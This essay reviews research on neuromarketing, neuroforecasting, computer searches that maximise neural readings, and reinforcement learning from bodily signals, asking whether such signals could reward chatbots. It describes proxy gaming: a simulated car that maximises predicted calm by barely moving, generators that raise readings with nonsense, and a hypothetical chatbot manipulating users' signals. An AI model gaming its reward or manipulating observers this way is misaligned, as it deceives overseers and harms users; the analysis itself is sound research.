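Companies usually test commercials by asking people whether they remember an advertisement, like it, or plan to buy the product. In the 2010s they spent about $750 million a year on such tests, according to MIT Technology Review. But people don't always predict their own purchases correctly, and what they report after a commercial may differ from what they felt while watching it. Neuromarketing vendors therefore offer EEG, skin conductance, heart rate, eye tracking and software that reads facial expressions.

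The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, organised the Neuro 1 trial, in which competing vendors analysed the same advertisements. Its 2011 report concluded that the technology was not yet "bona fide advertising science". Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness*, later analysed the vendors' results and found "no common truth" among them. Ramsøy (2026), in *From metric to model*, explains that even the vendors' scores for "engagement", the industry's most widely used measure, had little or no correlation with one another. Ramsøy, who works for the neuromarketing company Neurons, blames proprietary formulas that vendors often neither publish nor submit to independent tests.

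If two scores are uncorrelated, they can't both be good measures of engagement. The comparison doesn't show which vendor was wrong, though, and one vendor's score may have predicted sales well. Varan and colleagues write that vendors have encouraged buyers to expect their measures to be more reliable because they are biological. The trial is good evidence against that expectation. Two designers who bought "approval" scores from different companies might train quite different chatbots.

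### Which measures predicted sales

The Foundation followed this with a project, sponsored by six companies, in which academics compared the methods. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) showed 37 television commercials, each 30 seconds long, to 277 people. Of these, 186 answered questionnaires, and some of that group also took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Another 29 people wore sensors for skin conductance, heart rate and breathing while a camera tracked their eyes, another 29 wore EEG caps, and the other 33 watched in an fMRI scanner.

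Venkatraman and colleagues had sales results for 26 of the commercials, which had all aired on television. They measured advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. The elasticities that were clearly above zero averaged 0.14, so 10 percent more advertising would raise sales by about 1.4 percent. They then tested how well each set of measures explained the differences in elasticity between commercials.

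Questionnaires did better than any other set of measures used alone. For an advertiser who already uses questionnaires, it is more useful to compare how much each method adds to them. The table shows the share of the variation in elasticity that each combination explained, adjusted downward if a new measure explains no more than chance would. The last column gives the probability of an improvement at least that large if the added measures had no predictive value.

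| Added to the questionnaires | People analysed | Adjusted share explained | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 54% | |
| Implicit association test | 58 | 58% | 0.47 |
| Eye tracking | 29 | 50% | 0.39 |
| EEG | 29 | 52% | 0.40 |
| Skin conductance, heart rate, breathing | 29 | 38% | 0.95 |
| fMRI | 29 | 86% | 0.01 |

Only the brain scans made a significant difference, and of the four brain regions in that model, only the ventral striatum did so individually. Donoso cites this reward region in support of brain-based training. EEG and eye tracking predicted sales moderately well without the questionnaires, so they may have picked up much of the same information as the questionnaires did. Skin conductance didn't correlate significantly with any of the questionnaire answers.

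The fMRI result is promising but uncertain. The model behind it estimated 19 coefficients from only 26 commercials, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in the sample. The 86 percent measures how well the model fitted those commercials, not how well it predicts new ones. Testing five sets of measures also made a lucky result more likely, and the standard correction for this raises the p-value from 0.011 to 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The poor result for skin conductance is also uncertain, because it came from only 29 people and the researchers averaged responses over whole commercials, which could have hidden a brief but important reaction.

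Even if activity in the ventral striatum predicts sales, it may be a poor measure of approval. Venkatraman and colleagues associate it with wanting something, which can differ from liking it. Among these commercials, it had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much people said they liked the advertisement. A signal of wanting suits an advertiser, who needs people to want the product. But a chatbot rewarded for the same signal could learn to leave users wanting another answer, whether or not the last one helped.

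Another study had more favourable results for biometrics, the industry's term for readings such as heart rate, skin conductance and facial expressions. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, researchers compared biometrics with sales data and found some useful "under defined conditions", though no single measure worked everywhere. They also found that surveys added nothing, the opposite of what Venkatraman and colleagues had found. New Neuromarketing's *predicting advertising sales with biometrics* describes what is probably the same study, with more than 100 advertisements and over 1,000 people. Its example of a condition is humour, which may help to sell chocolate but not banking. If a reading's usefulness depends on such conditions, a designer would have to check it separately for each kind of request that a chatbot handles.

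### Forecasts from a few dozen brains

Neuroforecasting uses recordings from a small group to predict what a much larger public will do. Most of this research uses fMRI and concentrates on the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they considered 36 documentary films raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each participant had $5 and knew that one of their decisions, chosen at random, would count. Nobody knew which films would succeed until weeks later, when half had reached their funding targets.

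A model using selected brain regions forecast the films' success with 59.1 percent accuracy, and a model using the whole brain reached 67 percent. Forecasts based on the participants' own ratings and choices were 52.9 percent accurate, which was not significantly better than chance. With 32 new participants and 36 new films, accuracy was 61.1 percent using the selected regions and 55.8 percent using ratings and choices.

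These accuracies are modest, and simple rules could match them. In the first experiment, 10 of the 12 films pictured with a face succeeded, as did 2 of the 12 with a place and 6 of the 12 with text. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing for text, would have been right about 72 percent of the time, although nobody could have known that rule in advance. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1 percent of the time. Accumbens activity still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the type of picture, which is stronger evidence than the accuracies. In both experiments, the brain model also fitted the outcomes significantly better than the behavioural model did.

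Brain activity had no such advantage in predicting the participants' own funding decisions. Their ratings predicted these decisions with 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 57.8 percent for activity in the selected brain regions and 85.7 percent for the two combined. A designer who wants to know whether a particular user liked an answer would therefore probably do better to ask, at least if the user has no reason to hide their opinion out of politeness.

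Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, studied 32 YouTube videos. Videos that produced more activity in the accumbens and less in the anterior insula, a region associated with anxiety, had more views per day. The brain measures explained 28 percent of the variation in views, while the participants' ratings and their choices of what to watch didn't forecast views. But how long the participants kept watching explained 35 percent of the variation in how much of each video the public watched, while brain activity explained 16 percent. All the measures together explained 51 percent.

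The forecast of views depended on the brain's response to the first four seconds of a video. Average activity over the whole video didn't contribute significantly. This makes sense because views measure how many people start a video, but a policy rewarded for the same response could improve its openings and neglect everything after them.

### Why a few brains might be enough

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation for these results. They divide the value of an option o to a person i into two parts:

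U_io = V_ao + V_io

U is the total value, V_ao is the part that most people share, and V_io is the part particular to the individual. A person's choices reflect both parts. If the accumbens mostly reflects the shared part, averaging a few people's scans should give a good estimate of what the public will choose, even if those people have unusual tastes.

To test this, the researchers reused the scans from the crowdfunding and video projects and recruited new groups online to make similar choices. The table shows the share of the variation in the online groups' choices that each kind of laboratory data explained.

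| Online group | Laboratory choices | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, 2,956 people | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Videos, 992 people | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

Forecasts from laboratory choices got worse as the online group differed more from the laboratory group in age, income and similar traits. In the crowdfunding experiment, these forecasts explained 19 percent of the variation in outcomes for the most similar quarter of the online group and 8 percent for the least similar quarter. Forecasts from brain activity barely changed, explaining 21 and 23 percent. Samples of 20 to 25 scanned people seemed large enough.

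This supports the theory, but it isn't an independent replication, because the brain recordings came from the earlier studies by some of the same researchers. The online groups were also an imperfect substitute for the real market, since their preferences correlated at only 0.12 and 0.24 with the original outcomes on Kickstarter and YouTube. If the theory is correct, bodily readings used to train a chatbot would mostly reflect shared preferences and miss much of what a particular user needs. A runner and a retired builder with sore knees might respond similarly to an appealing answer but need different advice.

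Christin Scholz and colleagues found broader support when they pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, covering 572 people and 739 messages, in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025). The messages included marketing and health campaigns. Those that produced more brain activity associated with reward and with thinking about other people tended to be more effective, both with the people scanned and with large groups who weren't. The brain activity also gave information about effectiveness that the scanned people's own reports didn't. Because the data came from several laboratories, a chance result is unlikely. But the researchers can't yet explain why some of these links are stronger in some contexts than in others, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*.

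EEG would be much cheaper to use in training than fMRI, but the evidence for it is less consistent. Three papers link EEG with success outside the laboratory: *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (Yun, Heaton and colleagues, 2026), *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (2015) and *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*. But in the comparison by Venkatraman and colleagues, adding EEG to questionnaires did not improve prediction. EEG may work better for some kinds of material than for others, or some of these results may be largely due to chance.

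Vendors claim much more. According to Next TV's *CBS, Nielsen Put New Face on Ad Effectiveness*, the broadcaster CBS and units of Nielsen, a research company that sells such tests, reported that facial coding had a 9 percent relationship with sales, EEG 62 percent, and all their measures together 77 percent. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many advertisements were tested, because a combination of many measures can fit the results for a few advertisements very closely. Testing more people doesn't solve this problem. For *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation* (2019), Shestyuk, Kasinathan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nielsen, recorded EEG from 331 people. But each person watched an episode of one of only nine television shows, so the researchers had few outcomes to predict.

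### Predicting with a reading is different from optimising for it

All these results concern existing material. Someone who wants to optimise for a reading also needs to know whether raising it raises sales. A simple model shows why it may not, even if the reading predicts sales well. Suppose an advertisement's sensor reading is R = D + N, where D is how much the advertisement makes people want the product and N is everything else that affects the reading, such as loud music, and suppose sales depend only on D.

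If D and N vary independently and by the same amount across existing advertisements, the correlation between the score and D is 0.71. An advertisement that scores two points above average will typically be one point above average in D, so a company can use the score to pick advertisements that sell. But if an editor turns up the music in one of them and raises N by two points, the score rises by two points while sales stay the same. If the editor instead makes the product look more attractive and raises D by two points, the score rises by the same amount and sales improve. The company therefore can't use the correlation to predict whether an edit will improve sales, because that depends on whether the edit raises D or N.

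Choosing between versions of an advertisement can fail for the same reason. If the versions differ only in their music, the differences in their scores reflect only N, however well the score predicts sales across the whole market. Ramsøy makes the related point that a measure precise enough to tell a film of a funeral from one of a wedding may not be precise enough to distinguish two competent commercials for the same product.

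The industry has already begun to optimise advertisements for these responses. Emotiv, which sells EEG equipment, promotes EEG in *advanced tv ad testing* as a way to refine commercials during editing and compare versions before launch. Some companies also sell AI models that predict people's responses to a commercial without anyone having to watch it. Ramsøy warns of a feedback loop if advertisers use these predictions to select from AI-generated advertisements. Later training data would then contain more of the kinds of advertisement the model already scores highly, and less variety overall. Reward models face a similar risk when a policy starts producing whatever they score highly.

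Scholz and colleagues also think their findings suggest targets for designing better messages. They may be right, because if reward activity reflects how appealing a message is, editing the message to increase that activity could make it more persuasive. But there appear to be no published controlled tests in which researchers altered advertisements to raise a bodily or brain reading and then compared their sales. Companies may have run such tests privately, and an obscure published one may exist.

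Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. Editors would make two new versions of each of several dozen commercials, one to raise the bodily reading and one to improve questionnaire answers. Broadcasters would then show the original and new versions in randomly chosen regions, as Venkatraman and colleagues recommend for measuring elasticity more precisely. The questionnaire version is needed because any extra editing might improve a commercial. If sales rose by less than the relationship between readings and sales among the original commercials would predict, part of the increase in the reading probably came from something other than a greater desire to buy. The most relevant part of the test for reinforcement learning would be repeating the editing over several rounds, to see whether that shortfall grows as editors get better at raising the reading.

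## What happens when a computer searches for stimuli that raise a neural reading?

The reading usually rises. In monkeys, computer-made pictures have caused brain cells to fire more than any photograph did. In people, sentences and pictures that a computer picked or made have increased activity in the brain regions the researchers chose. Neuroscientists have run controlled tests of this kind for years to learn what the brain responds to, but such tests seem to be missing from published advertising research. Few of the neuroscientists also measured whether anyone liked the stimuli or benefited from them, and the results from those who did are mixed.

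### Live brains and models of brains

In every search, the computer repeatedly shows a stimulus, measures the response and changes the stimulus, keeping the changes that raise the reading. The response can come from a live brain or from a model that predicts how a brain would respond.

*Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for pictures that made brain cells in live monkeys fire faster. Each picture was generated from a list of 4,096 numbers. A computer program began with 40 lists that produced random grey textures. A monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded how fast a brain cell fired. The program kept the ten lists whose pictures drew the strongest responses and made 30 new ones by recombining and randomly changing lists, favouring those that had done well. It repeated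 this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

In a model-based search, the model acts as a reward model. The computer chooses stimuli using only the model's predictions, and the researchers show only the best ones to a real brain. This allows far larger searches. A person would need about seven months to read 1.8 million sentences at ten seconds each without breaks, but a model can score them all without anyone reading them. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated their search method on artificial neurons because many of the experiments would have been impractical with real ones.

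When the search relies on a model to predict the neural reading, a stimulus can raise the prediction because the brain would respond to it or because the model is wrong about it. The search selects both kinds, and errors become more likely as the stimuli become less like those the model was trained on. Measuring a live brain's responses instead avoids this problem, although some stimuli will still be selected because noise in the recording happened to raise their readings. Neither kind of search shows whether the person approves of the result.

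### Pictures for monkeys' brain cells

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT used a model for their search. They recorded from V4, an area partway along the brain's visual pathway, in three macaques, modelled each recording site, and generated pictures that the model predicted would activate it strongly. The ordinary pictures in the study were 640 grey images of objects such as animals, cars and faces, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples*, a later paper that reuses the recordings.

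Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells* reports that the new pictures caused more firing than any picture of a real object at 40 of 59 sites, and that the response was generally 39 percent above the previous maximum. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping others quiet, and the generated pictures did this significantly better than real-world ones for 25 of 33 sites. The pictures didn't resemble natural objects, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*.

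Ponce's live searches targeted the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area where many cells respond to faces or objects. In almost all of the 35 experiments, the pictures drew stronger responses over the rounds. The strongest responses to generated and natural pictures differed significantly in only 16 experiments, and the generated picture drew the stronger response in 14 of those. One site responded about 4 percent more strongly to a photograph of a familiar carer in a mask and gown than to the generated pictures.

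Some of the generated pictures contained recognisable parts of faces or bodies, but many showed no identifiable object. The search for one cell produced a brown shape on a plain background, topped by a small pinkish-brown blob with dark spots. When the researchers tested 2,550 natural pictures on the same cell, it responded most to pictures of monkeys. The generated picture seems to have only some of a monkey's features.

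This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about microscopic smiley faces, except that the recogniser here was a cell in a living brain. The cell responded more strongly to the blob than to another monkey, though the monkey itself could presumably tell the two apart. Hibbard's argument that a good recogniser would reject crude imitations therefore depends on where one takes the reading, because a whole brain may reject an imitation that one part of it responds to strongly.

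Neither experiment measured whether the monkeys liked looking at the pictures, and cells in visual areas aren't known to signal approval. But Ponce and colleagues also succeeded when they targeted the average response across all sites on an electrode array. They suggested that coarser measurements such as fMRI, which researchers can use in people, might work too.

Both methods are still used with monkeys. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes live searches with two picture generators running side by side. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes searches for pictures that produce the weakest and strongest responses in models.

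### Sentences for the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a model to look for sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain regions that process language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers trained the model to predict the readers' average response, using the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an older language model, as input. Its predictions for new sentences correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, while noise would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.56.

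The researchers then scored about 1.8 million existing sentences and chose 250 with very high predicted activity and 250 with very low predicted activity. In three new people, the high-scoring sentences produced 85.7 percent more activity than ordinary sentences, and the low-scoring ones produced 97.5 percent less. Another four people read the sentences in blocks of the same type, and the differences were smaller, at 12.9 percent more and 56.6 percent less.

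The exciting sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the quiet ones "We were sitting on the couch." About 3,600 other people rated the sentences for qualities such as grammar, plausibility and how positive the content was. Across all 2,000 sentences, activity was higher for those rated less grammatical (a correlation of −0.31), less plausible (−0.30) and less positive (−0.22). The raters didn't say whether they liked the sentences or found them useful.

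In a smaller test with two people, the computer altered random sentences to raise the predicted activity instead of choosing existing ones. Activity rose by 57 percent, but many of the altered sentences were little more than lists of words. This method is closer to training a chatbot, which also writes new text. A chatbot rewarded for activity in the language network could earn more reward by making less sense.

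Tuckute and colleagues chose the language network to study language, not approval, so their results don't imply that nonsense would raise every brain signal. Activity in a reward region might rise more for better sentences. But someone who treated language-network activity as a sign of engagement, and didn't ask readers about the text, would have judged this search a success.

### Pictures for the amygdala

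The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is a more likely source of an approval signal because it is involved in emotion. Jang and Kragel (2025) modelled it in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, using scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. The model's predictions correlated with measured activity at only about 0.05 on average, which was above chance but allows large errors.

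Jang and Kragel tested the models on photographs that other people had rated. The predicted amygdala response rose with pleasantness among neutral and pleasant pictures, but with unpleasantness among unpleasant ones, so a search could raise the prediction by finding either more pleasant or more unpleasant pictures. Fine visual detail also raised it. Jang and Kragel also generated pictures to activate the models, but tested them only on the models, and nobody has shown that they affect a real amygdala. Nobody rated how pleasant these pictures were.

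In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) scanned people. They built models from data on eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs, then altered 65 photographs with neutral predicted responses to raise or lower the predicted amygdala response. They used one set of models to guide the changes and a separate set to choose the final pictures, which reduces the risk of choosing a picture because of one model's errors. They also stopped each search early because later pictures tended to look alike.

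The pictures meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles with visible teeth. In six new people, they produced clearly more amygdala activity than the original photographs. But they did no better than the 65 ordinary photographs with the highest predicted activity out of 72,000 (p = 0.870). The pictures meant to lower activity didn't differ significantly from the originals.

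Chen and colleagues warn that a search may exploit a model's prediction errors when it produces unusual pictures. In their scans, the models correctly predicted that brain responses would rise, but the search had no measurable advantage over choosing existing photographs. They didn't report whether people liked the pictures.

### Searches with a person in the loop

In *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with live brain scans. Ten people watched a flickering checkerboard while a program adjusted its contrast and flicker rate. The reward was activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process most visual input. Each trial had five seconds of flickering and eleven of rest, so a run of 35 trials took about nine minutes.

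In all 20 runs, two for each person, the program settled on the highest contrast available. The flicker rate varied more, ending at the top of the range in 11 runs, the bottom in eight and the middle in one. For six of the ten people, the two runs ended at different rates. The program therefore learned to set the contrast, which has an obvious effect on the visual cortex, but probably didn't learn to set the flicker rate. The researchers hope to use the method to tune AI-generated text, video or music to relieve pain or anxiety. They didn't measure whether people liked the checkerboard, and probably few did.

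Two EEG experiments compared the result with people's own judgements. In *Brain-Computer Interface for Generating Personally Attractive Images* (2021), Michiel Spapé and colleagues recorded 30 people's responses to computer-generated faces and used them to generate a face each person should find attractive. In a double-blind comparison with control faces, these faces matched people's own judgements well. This is the best evidence here that a brain reading can lead to something people like. But the system combined features of faces that had produced the right response, and didn't search repeatedly for a stronger response.

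*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used repeated feedback. Ten people each memorised a picture, then looked at others while the system tried to generate pictures that would produce a similar EEG response to the memorised one. They also rated how similar each new picture was to the memorised one, but the system didn't use these ratings. The ratings rose over the rounds, so the search improved perceived similarity as well as the EEG score. The score and the ratings were also correlated, but the researchers excluded four of the ten people from that analysis because of poor recordings and didn't report a numerical threshold for exclusion.

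The same ten people then rated how happy pictures made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The system used these ratings as feedback instead of EEG, so the result doesn't show that EEG feedback could have made anyone happier. Li and colleagues point out that different pictures can produce similar EEG responses. A system could therefore reproduce the response to a pleasant picture by showing a picture that the person wouldn't choose.

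### A music generator tuned on alpha waves

In *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models* (2026), Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues trained a system to produce new stimuli by itself. They wanted MusicGen, an AI music generator, to make music that increases alpha waves. Alpha waves are brain waves of 8 to 13 cycles per second that are strong when people are awake but relaxed.

Forty-nine people wore a consumer EEG headband with one channel, in classrooms, offices and homes. They sat in silence with their eyes closed and then listened to music, and between them they heard 43 tracks. The researchers scored each session by the proportional change in alpha power:

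r = (alpha during music − alpha during silence) / alpha during silence

If alpha power rose from 100 to 120, the score was 0.2. The researchers then cut each track into about 20 to 25 seven-second clips and gave every clip the score for the whole session. A calming introduction and a noisy finale in the same track therefore got the same score.

Neupane and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher score. Its error, which is lower when the model gives the correct clip a higher probability, fell from 0.90 to 0.34 on the training clips and from 0.80 to 0.56 on separate validation clips. By the paper's formula, always giving both clips an even chance would produce an error of 0.69, and always giving the correct clip a probability of 57 percent would produce 0.56, so the model had learned only a little. They attribute the gap between the training and validation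 errors mostly to having only 43 distinct scores.

The researchers then used the predicted rewards to tune MusicGen by reinforcement learning, on generated clips of about five seconds. The predicted reward rose from −3 to 9 over 7,000 steps. In this kind of reward model, the difference between two clips' scores gives the predicted odds that one beats the other. If the published curve shows raw scores, a 12-point rise means predicted odds of more than 160,000 to 1 in favour of the later music. The validation results don't justify such confidence. The researchers also didn't penalise moving away from the original generator, as Donoso's formula does, although they adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

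Finally, people listened to music from both versions of the generator. The table shows the predicted reward at the start and end of training and the average change in listeners' alpha power from baseline, in the headband's units.

| Measure | Original generator | Tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | −3 | 9 |
| Change in lower alpha band | −4,059 | −3,950 |
| Change in upper alpha band | −7,363 | −5,632 |

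Alpha power fell with both versions. The fall was slightly smaller with the tuned one, but not significantly so (p = 0.381). If the baseline was again silence with closed eyes, some fall is unsurprising, because alpha waves are especially strong in that state. Anyone who opened their eyes when the music started would probably have shown a fall whatever they heard.

The rising reward shows that the generator learned to produce music the reward model scored highly, but not that the music affected listeners as predicted, since no listener took part in those 7,000 steps. The reward model may have been wrong about the new music, or right about an effect too small to detect with one electrode and a few listeners.

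The listening test was too small to tell these explanations apart. Neupane and colleagues don't give the number of listeners, but the test statistics imply probably between three and nine for each version. If the test compared the upper alpha band, the results are compatible with the tuned music being anywhere from about 12,000 units worse to 16,000 units better, a range much wider than either average fall. If the true effect is as small as the observed one, a comparison of separate groups would need hundreds of listeners in each to detect it reliably. The result therefore doesn't show whether the training worked.

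Nobody reported asking the listeners whether they felt calmer or enjoyed the music, so even a large rise in alpha waves wouldn't have shown that they did. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) instead tuned a piano music generator on predicted quality ratings, then asked 14 people to rate the results. The average rating improved, but training for too long made the pieces much less varied, just as pushing the score higher reduced variety in the studies of amygdala pictures. So training on a predicted reward can lead to real improvement, at least when it stops in time.

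### Cheaper predictions

By November 2026, anyone could use a web service to predict EEG responses without recruiting volunteers. *Concept2Brain* describes the model behind it, which takes a picture or text and generates the EEG response a person might have to it. The developers report that the model's output closely resembles real responses to natural scenes. They offer it for creating research datasets, but someone could also use it to score thousands of pictures or chatbot answers and keep those with the strongest predicted response.

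That would make the search take much less effort, but checking the results on people would take as much as before. Matching real responses to ordinary scenes is also a weaker test of the model than predicting responses to pictures that a search has chosen for their extreme scores. Anyone using the service this way would still need to record EEG from new people at several points in the search, and ask them separately what they thought of the stimuli. If the predicted response kept rising after the measured one had levelled off, the search would have started to select stimuli whose effect the model overestimates. If the measured response kept rising while people's opinions of the stimuli got worse, the model would be predicting the reading accurately, but the reading would be a poor measure of approval.

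## What have AI systems trained on bodily signals learned to do?

AI systems trained on bodily signals have learned small tasks, such as steering a simulated car through a maze, winning simple computer games and drawing better cats. In several experiments, a bodily signal helped a system learn faster than it did from the task's own reward. But nearly all these systems, like the music generator tuned on alpha waves, learned from recordings or a model's predictions, so they had no observer to influence. None of the experiments tested for manipulation, where a system raises an observer's reading in some way other than doing the task better.

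### A car trained on a driver's pulse

A car that loses reward only when it crashes has to crash many times before it learns to drive, and the reward doesn't make it easy to identify which earlier decision caused each crash. Human drivers get tense before a crash, and in *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) tried to give a simulated car the same early warning.

Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a virtual maze of walls and ramps while a light sensor measured the pulse in one finger. Pulse amplitude falls when people are startled or anxious, because the body diverts blood from the hands to the muscles and vital organs. In one recording, a driver swerved to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall, and the amplitude began to fall before the collision.

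McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict pulse amplitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead of the car. It predicted lower amplitudes, and so more stress, close to walls and in tight turns. Its typical error on unseen parts of the recordings was between 0.10 and 0.19. Random guesses had an error about 0.21 larger on average, but this is a weak comparison because always guessing a driver's average would also beat them. The main results used the network trained on the man whose pulse was the hardest to predict of the four drivers, though the other networks gave similar results.

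The car then practised without any human driver. Its reward at each moment was:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the task reward, and r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, used as a measure of calm. The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1. The car learned only from the task reward when λ was 1 and only from the predicted calm when λ was 0. Its task was to drive fast, get far from the start, or reach a goal, depending on the version. A crash ended the attempt and carried a 10-point penalty.

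With a weight of 0.25, the car got better at its tasks and learned to avoid crashes sooner than with the task reward alone. With a low λ, it stayed safe by barely moving.

Suppose, for example, that driving through the maze has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted calm of 0.7, while standing still in an open space has a task reward of 0 and a predicted calm of 0.9.

| Weight λ | Reward for driving | Reward for standing still |
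|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 0.10 | 0.710 | 0.810 |

With these numbers, driving increases the car's total reward only if λ is above 0.2. Below that, the car loses more reward by making its imaginary driver nervous than it gains by making progress.

This was a proxy failure, not manipulation. Nobody was watching the car, and the network didn't change during training, so the car could only choose which views to show it. The car didn't have to exploit a mistake in the network either, because a real passenger would probably also feel calm in a stationary car. Even a perfectly accurate prediction could therefore be a poor measure of good driving. To manipulate someone, the car would have needed a live passenger and a way to soothe them without changing how it drove, such as playing soft music.

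McDuff and Kapoor could see the failure because they also measured speed and distance. Anyone who looked only at the predicted pulse would have thought that the car that barely moved had driven best.

They also tried reducing the weight of the predicted pulse during training by setting λ to 1 − 1/N on the Nth attempt. Predicted calm then has all the weight in the first attempt's reward and 10 percent of it in the tenth's. This car drove for longer without crashing than one with a constant λ of 0.25. When they replaced the predicted pulse with a simple formula based on the distance to the wall, the car did worse at learning to drive fast. The network therefore seems to have learned more from the drivers' pulses than how close the wall was.

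### Error signals and smiles

Other early experiments used signals from people who were watching a system, not doing the task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), five people wore EEG caps while a program played three simple grid games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. A decoder looked for error-related potentials after each move. Its accuracy index in a maze game was 0.89, and still 0.81 when the researchers trained it on people's responses to a different game, in which the program had to catch a falling egg.

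In the simplest version, the program lost reward whenever the decoder detected an error. It learned faster than it did without brain signals but needed an average of about 2,070 judgements to master the maze. At 1.5 seconds per move, that would take about 52 minutes. Each session lasted less than 15 minutes, so the researchers probably reused recorded responses instead of having someone watch throughout.

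In the improved version, people watched up to 20 sample games before training began. The researchers trained a reward model on their brain responses and combined its output with the game's own reward. This version needed 76 percent fewer judgements, and the program learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals. To limit the harm from decoding errors, the researchers reduced the weight of the human signal over time, which McDuff and Kapoor also did in one of their tests.

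The decoder recognised 77 percent of moves into a wrong square, but 72 percent of mistakes in which the program stayed where it was. Nine of the ten mistakes it detected most reliably were moves. The difference is small, but it would mean that the program was penalised slightly less often for doing nothing than for making a wrong move. The car also failed by doing nothing.

Xu and colleagues argue that error-related potentials are better than button presses. When they asked online workers to label a program's moves by hand, the workers correctly labelled only 53 percent of the wrong moves, even at the slowest speed. That figure excludes trials in which workers labelled fewer than half of the moves. But the EEG volunteers were supervised in person, while the online workers were anonymous, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

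Facial expressions have also worked as a training signal. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used webcams to record the expressions of 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches by a drawing program. They trained a model to predict these expressions, then trained the program to make sketches predicted to produce more smiles and fewer frowns.

New volunteers judged the sketches without knowing which version had drawn them. They preferred the new version's sketches 62 percent of the time (2,843 to 1,770). Only 79 people judged, giving about 59 ratings each, so there were fewer independent opinions than ratings. In a separate test with 76 people, the new version's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness.

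The drawing improved, because the new program's rhinoceroses looked like rhinoceroses, while the old program's often looked nothing like them. The new cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's smiley faces, and it is harmless because the designers wanted cats that people like.

People also smiled for reasons that had nothing to do with the drawing. Some smiled at the idea of an AI making sketches or at their own face on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. These smiles mostly added noise because the program controlled only the sketch. If it had controlled the whole page, it might have learned to show people their own faces more often.

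Jaques and colleagues suggest that a system rewarded for people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Hibbard made much the same argument in 2001. An experiment with sketches offers little support for this argument, because a drawing program has few ways to harm anyone.

They also describe a 2016 project by Goren Gordon and colleagues, which is closer to the case of a policy with a live observer. A robot that taught children a second language adapted its behaviour to their facial expressions, and its reward depended on how pleased and engaged they looked. But a robot could keep a child engaged just by being funny, without teaching the child any words.

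### Language models

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, though with very little data recorded directly from readers. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025) added predicted eye movements to a reward model, rather than new recordings. Programs trained on older recordings of people reading predicted measures such as how long a reader would look at each word of a chatbot's answer.

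These predictions helped the reward model identify the answer people had preferred. With a version of Llama 3, an open language model, accuracy rose from 65.9 to 70.2 percent on one set of answers and from 54.7 to 62.3 percent on another, using the best variant for each. Guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the improved reward model, so it is unclear whether the chatbot's answers would have been better.

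Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write that eye tracking "does not suffer from human biases", but they derived all their gaze data from the text, which the reward model already had. The reward model's improvement therefore can't reflect what any particular reader thought of an answer, though it may reflect useful knowledge about how people read in general.

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used real EEG from an existing set of recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. The researchers counted a positive sentence as preferred to a neutral or negative one, though the readers made no such choices, and trained a decoder to pick the "preferred" sentence in each pair.

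| What the decoder received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% |

The EEG therefore added some information, but most came from the text. The information was about how positive a sentence was, which is different from whether the reader approved of it, since people can enjoy a scathing review.

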